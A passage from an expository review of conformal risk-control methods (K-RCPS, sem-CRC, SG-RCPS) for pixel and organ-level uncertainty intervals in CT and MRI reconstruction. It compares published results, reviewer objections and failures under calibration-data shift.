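| Real microscope noise | 0.038 (9.6%) | 0.038 (7.4%) | 0.036 (9.8%) |

QUTCC had the shortest intervals of the three on every task, though on MRI the difference from K-RCPS was negligible. The difference was largest for Poisson noise, which is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones. On that task, K-RCPS intervals missed only 4.5% of pixels, less than half of what the target allowed, so they were longer partly because the calibration was too cautious. Ye and colleagues say QUTCC helps most when uncertainty varies a lot across the image.

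The guarantees also differ. QUTCC uses the same correction for calibration set size as CRC, while K-RCPS has the stricter RCPS guarantee, which tends to make its intervals longer.

The comparison is limited evidence of how K-RCPS performs on diffusion models, because Ye and colleagues applied it to quantile-regression networks, with only two groups of pixels and no CT scans. But it is a useful outside test of whether grouping pixels shortens intervals, and the benefit was small. K-RCPS intervals were 1% shorter than single-factor intervals on MRI and 5% shorter on Gaussian noise, but they also missed slightly more pixels on both tasks. On the other three tasks they were no shorter, although they missed fewer pixels. More groups might have helped, since Teneggi and colleagues used at least four.

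## From pixels to organs in CT

K-RCPS limits how many pixels fall outside their intervals, but not where those pixels are. The 5% tolerance in the 2023 CT test allows about 13,100 such pixels per slice on average. A round lesion 12 pixels across, or about 9 mm if the slice shows a field 38 cm wide, covers about 113 pixels. The intervals could miss the true value at every pixel in the lesion, and the loss would rise by only 0.04 percentage points.

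Minimizing the mean interval length can make this worse. The ideal solution widens the intervals in each group of pixels until a little more width would cover the same additional fraction of pixels in every group. If the errors in each group fall off exponentially with size, the miss rate is then proportional to their spread. A tissue with errors spread twice as widely therefore has twice the miss rate, because covering its remaining pixels takes more width than covering pixels elsewhere.

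### Pixels that vary together

Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023) object in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems* that separate pixel intervals ignore the correlation between pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have nearly the same brightness, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Separate intervals from 0.4 to 0.6 also allow 0.4 at one pixel and 0.6 at the other, which never happens. Over thousands of pixels, nearly all the images the intervals allow are impossible, so the intervals exaggerate the uncertainty.

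When a radiologist suspects a nodule, the interval at each of its pixels may include both the nodule's brightness and that of the surrounding tissue. The intervals don't show whether the pixels could all change together, which would make the nodule disappear, or only separately, which would make it look grainy.

Belhasin and colleagues instead put intervals around principal components, the patterns of joint variation that best describe how a diffusion model's samples differ. They tested this on 8 × 8 patches of color face photographs. The resulting regions were about 10 times smaller than those from pixel intervals when the model sharpened images or filled in missing parts, and about 100 times smaller when it added color. Size here is the geometric mean of the interval lengths, which falls sharply if many of the patterns hardly vary.

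The tests included Conffusion but not K-RCPS. The objection still applies to K-RCPS because it changes how much the intervals widen but keeps a separate interval for each pixel. The objection is about how informative the intervals are, and doesn't affect the guarantee on the number of missed pixels. Belhasin and colleagues acknowledge that principal components may be less intuitive than pixel intervals on a whole image.

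K-RCPS uses each pixel's position, but position is a poor guide to anatomy in CT. The same pixel may show liver in one patient and stomach in another, so the pixel's error rate is an average over different tissues. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, also warn that grouping pixels by position may fail in CT scans with large anatomical variation.

### A separate widening for each organ

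In their 2025 paper, Teneggi and colleagues group pixels by organ, using a method called sem-CRC ("sem" for semantic). A segmentation model assigns every voxel (a pixel in a three-dimensional scan) to an organ. Each organ k has its own λ_k, and each of its voxels gets the interval [l − λ_k, u + λ_k]. The interval at the same position can therefore be widened by the liver's λ_k in one patient and the stomach's in another.

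The remaining steps follow K-RCPS closely. Organs differ in size between patients, so the convex problem weights each λ_k by the organ's average number of voxels. The last step uses the CRC condition, though the method also works with RCPS.

The guarantee for the whole scan holds even if the segmentation is wrong. The segmentation model is fixed before calibration and treats every scan the same way, so the losses remain exchangeable. If it confuses the pancreas with the bowel, the intervals may become longer than necessary, but the overall risk stays within the tolerance. In the tests, the labels overlapped reasonably well with the reference annotations, with mean F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match).

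### Tests without diffusion models

Teneggi and colleagues tested sem-CRC on 1,429 scans from the TotalSegmentator collection and 1,000 from FLARE23. They trained 3D U-Nets, a common type of image network, with quantile regression to output the 10th and 90th percentiles of each voxel's value. The tests therefore don't show how well organ groups work with a diffusion model's samples, and the intervals don't guarantee anything about a next sample.

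The first task was to remove added noise with a standard deviation of 85 HU, about a third of that in the 2023 CT test. For the second task, the researchers simulated the X-ray measurements of a low-dose scan and computed an image from them with filtered backprojection, a standard reconstruction formula. A U-Net then cleaned up the image. This is more realistic than adding noise to a finished image, but the measurements were still simulated.

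The segmentation model labelled nine organs and large vessels. The rest of the body and the background formed two more groups. Each calibration used 512 scans, 32 of them for the anchor, with a tolerance of ε = 0.10. The researchers repeated the calibration 20 times and measured the results on 128 other scans each time.

The table gives the mean interval length in hundredths of the brightness range, so 10 corresponds to 42.5 HU. The last column is for a variant that controls the risk in each organ separately.

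| Task and data | CRC | K-CRC | sem-CRC | Per-organ sem-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, TotalSegmentator | 11.60 | 9.37 | 8.72 | 11.84 |
| Denoising, FLARE23 | 9.16 | 6.81 | 6.36 | 8.06 |
| Reconstruction, TotalSegmentator | 10.43 | 9.32 | 8.95 | 12.43 |
| Reconstruction, FLARE23 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.18 | 7.72 |

For denoising on TotalSegmentator, sem-CRC's intervals were 25% shorter than CRC's (37 versus 49 HU). But K-CRC, which groups pixels by position, achieved about three quarters of this reduction. The same was roughly true in the other two cases where grouping helped. Grouping by position may work better than the criticism suggests because position is enough to separate the body from the background, which is usually near the edge of the image.

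Some of sem-CRC's 4–7% improvement over K-CRC may come from a better anchor rather than from the organ labels. Both methods used 32 scans to find the anchor, but K-CRC used only 50 voxels in the convex problem, while sem-CRC used about 3,000 so that even the smallest organ was represented.

Grouping made no real difference to interval length for reconstruction on FLARE23. The three lengths differed by at most 0.02, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.1. This is probably because the U-Net's starting intervals needed little widening, so there was little added width for grouping to reduce.

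### Controlling the risk in each organ

CRC, K-CRC and sem-CRC all kept the overall risk below 10%, but by covering more of the background than necessary and too little of the organs. If half of a slice is background and the intervals cover all of it, 20% of the body can fall outside them at an overall risk of 10%.

Fischer, Willms and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Subgroup-Specific Risk-Controlled Dose Estimation in Radiotherapy* (2024). They applied ordinary RCPS to a network that predicts the radiation dose at each point in a patient's body. In head and neck treatments, the intervals missed the true dose at only 8.9% of all points, within the 10% target. Inside the radiation beam, where the dose matters most, the intervals missed it at every point.

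Their remedy, SG-RCPS, still uses one scaling factor for all the intervals, but stops narrowing them as soon as the risk bound for either the beam or the background reaches the limit. This reduced misses in the beam to between 2.4% and 8.4% for four parts of the body, and to 17.6% for the head and neck. For each part of the body, the calibration data were only three beam segments from one patient. With δ = 0.10, the Hoeffding bound they used needs at least 116 independent images to certify a 10% risk, so the study shows the problem but is a weaker test of the guarantee.

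Per-organ sem-CRC calibrates each organ's λ_k separately, so that on average at most 10% of the voxels in each organ fall outside their intervals. It was the only method tested that controlled the risk in every organ. This lengthened the intervals from 8.95 to 12.43 (38 to 53 HU) for reconstruction on TotalSegmentator, but for denoising on FLARE23, its intervals were 12% shorter than those of plain CRC, despite its stronger guarantee.

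The quality of the segmentation does matter here. The liver's guarantee covers the voxels that the segmentation model labels as liver, which may not match the true liver exactly. If the model labels a tumor at the liver's edge as "body", the liver's guarantee doesn't cover it.

Even with perfect organ labels, the intervals could miss an entire small lesion without exceeding the organ's tolerance. If a liver covers 20,000 pixels of a slice, a 10% tolerance allows 2,000 misses, enough for about 18 lesions of 113 pixels each. The guarantee also applies to each organ separately, and does not limit the chance that at least one of them exceeds the tolerance.

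### Objections from the reviewers

The paper appeared at MICCAI 2025, which publishes its reviews. One reviewer recommended rejection because Fischer and colleagues had already controlled the risk in separate regions, and called it trivial that calibrating on individual structures gives tighter intervals. Teneggi and colleagues replied that Fischer's method, SG-RCPS, does not minimize interval length and widens intervals by the same factor everywhere, whereas sem-CRC uses a separate factor for each organ.

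The reply is right about the method, although the two papers share a goal. Fischer and colleagues used a single factor because they define the beam by the true dose, which is unknown for a new patient, so they could not have applied a separate factor to the beam. Organ labels are available for every new scan. The results also contradict the claim that tighter intervals are trivial, since controlling each organ separately produced longer intervals than sem-CRC in all four cases.

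Another reviewer asked why the background was so heavily overcovered, and whether a negative λ could correct this. The authors answered that the U-Net's output was already good enough there, and that negative values might break the convexity of the optimization problem. They called the suggestion a great point for further improvement. It looks especially promising for per-organ control, where the final search changes one λ at a time and does not need convexity. A negative λ also would not void any guarantee about a next sample, because these U-Net intervals have none.

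Another objection was that physicians and regulators would not know how to interpret the results, or whether to prefer lower risk or shorter intervals. Teneggi and colleagues replied that the choice depends on the task. Planning the removal of a tumor calls for controlling risk in the affected organ, while measuring the total volume of lesions across the abdomen calls for short intervals overall. They suggested that clinicians could choose the lowest radiation dose at which the target organ's risk is controlled and its intervals are short enough, and that regulators could set standards for both risk and interval length.

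The reviewer then recommended acceptance. Combining the two standards makes sense, because useless intervals could satisfy either one alone. The proposal about dose is less developed, because the study simulated only one low dose and did not involve physicians. Calibrating at several doses and then choosing the lowest acceptable one would also raise the selection problem a hospital faces when choosing the best of 12 settings. Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, note a similar gap in MRI, where conformal prediction does not directly provide a way to choose how much to speed up a scan.

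Other methods do not require physicians to interpret pixel intervals. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, compute an interval for a clinical measurement, such as the amount of fat in a CT slice. With a 90% target, their intervals contained the true amount 90.2% of the time, while intervals derived from calibrated pixel bounds were three times as long but contained it only 31.6% of the time. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, describe pixel intervals as unintuitive and instead mark the regions of an image that a user can trust.

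### When the calibration data do not match the clinic

In the sem-CRC tests, the calibration and test scans always came from the same dataset, although the U-Nets were trained on a different one. The results therefore don't show how sem-CRC performs when a hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the calibration set.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues warn that conformal prediction needs a relatively large calibration set from the same distribution as the test data. They calibrated on 689 brain scans and 50 knee scans, and they attribute the lower uncertainty values for knees to the smaller set. The comparison is weak evidence for this explanation, because knees and brains differ in many other ways. The smaller set should also have made the intervals wider, because it increases the margin in the Hoeffding bound they used. If the data are exchangeable, a small calibration set mainly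 widens the intervals, but a mismatch between calibration and test data can invalidate the guarantee at any sample size.

Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, measured the effect of such a mismatch. They studied segmentation rather than reconstruction, but their guarantee also requires exchangeability. A network gives each voxel a score for each organ, and calibration sets the score above which the voxel counts as part of that organ. They aimed to miss at most 10% of an organ's voxels on average, with δ = 0.10.

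The researchers calibrated on AMOS, a public collection of CT scans. On other AMOS scans, every organ's miss rate stayed within the limit in at least 95% of the splits. They then applied the same thresholds to 163 scans of cancer and surgery patients from another collection, RAOS, and the miss rate exceeded the limit for 7 of the 12 organs. It rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney. For two of the other five organs, the adrenal glands, the threshold was zero, so the network labelled every voxel as part of the gland and could not miss any. Only the bladder, liver and stomach stayed within the limit with a threshold above zero.

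Surgery does not seem to explain the failures, since the average miss rate was 11.1% in the cancer group and 12.2% in patients with an organ removed. The data lacked scanner and protocol details, so the cause remains unknown. With only 59 calibration scans, typically two organs exceeded the limit, because the larger safety margin lowered the thresholds. The network then missed less of each organ but included more surrounding tissue.

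*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) lists reweighting the calibration data and collecting new data as remedies for such a shift. Adhikary and colleagues collected new data, because reweighting corrects for a different mix of scans but may not be enough if the relation between scans and correct labels has also changed. Using the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, they restored the guarantee for six organs with 25 RAOS scans while keeping the segmentations usable. With the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, they needed 30 to 40 scans.

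CRC, the type of guarantee used in the sem-CRC tests, needed only 10 to 15 scans, but more individual cases exceeded the limit for an organ. When each method had 25 scans, up to 17.4% of cases exceeded it under CRC, compared with at most 1.0% under the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. All the new scans came from one site, so these numbers may be optimistic.

Recalibrating a reconstruction method requires reference images instead of organ labels. To get them, a hospital would have to scan some patients at both low and full dose, or simulate low-dose scans from full-dose ones. Simulation avoids the extra radiation, but the simulated scans have to match real low-dose scans from the hospital's own scanner.
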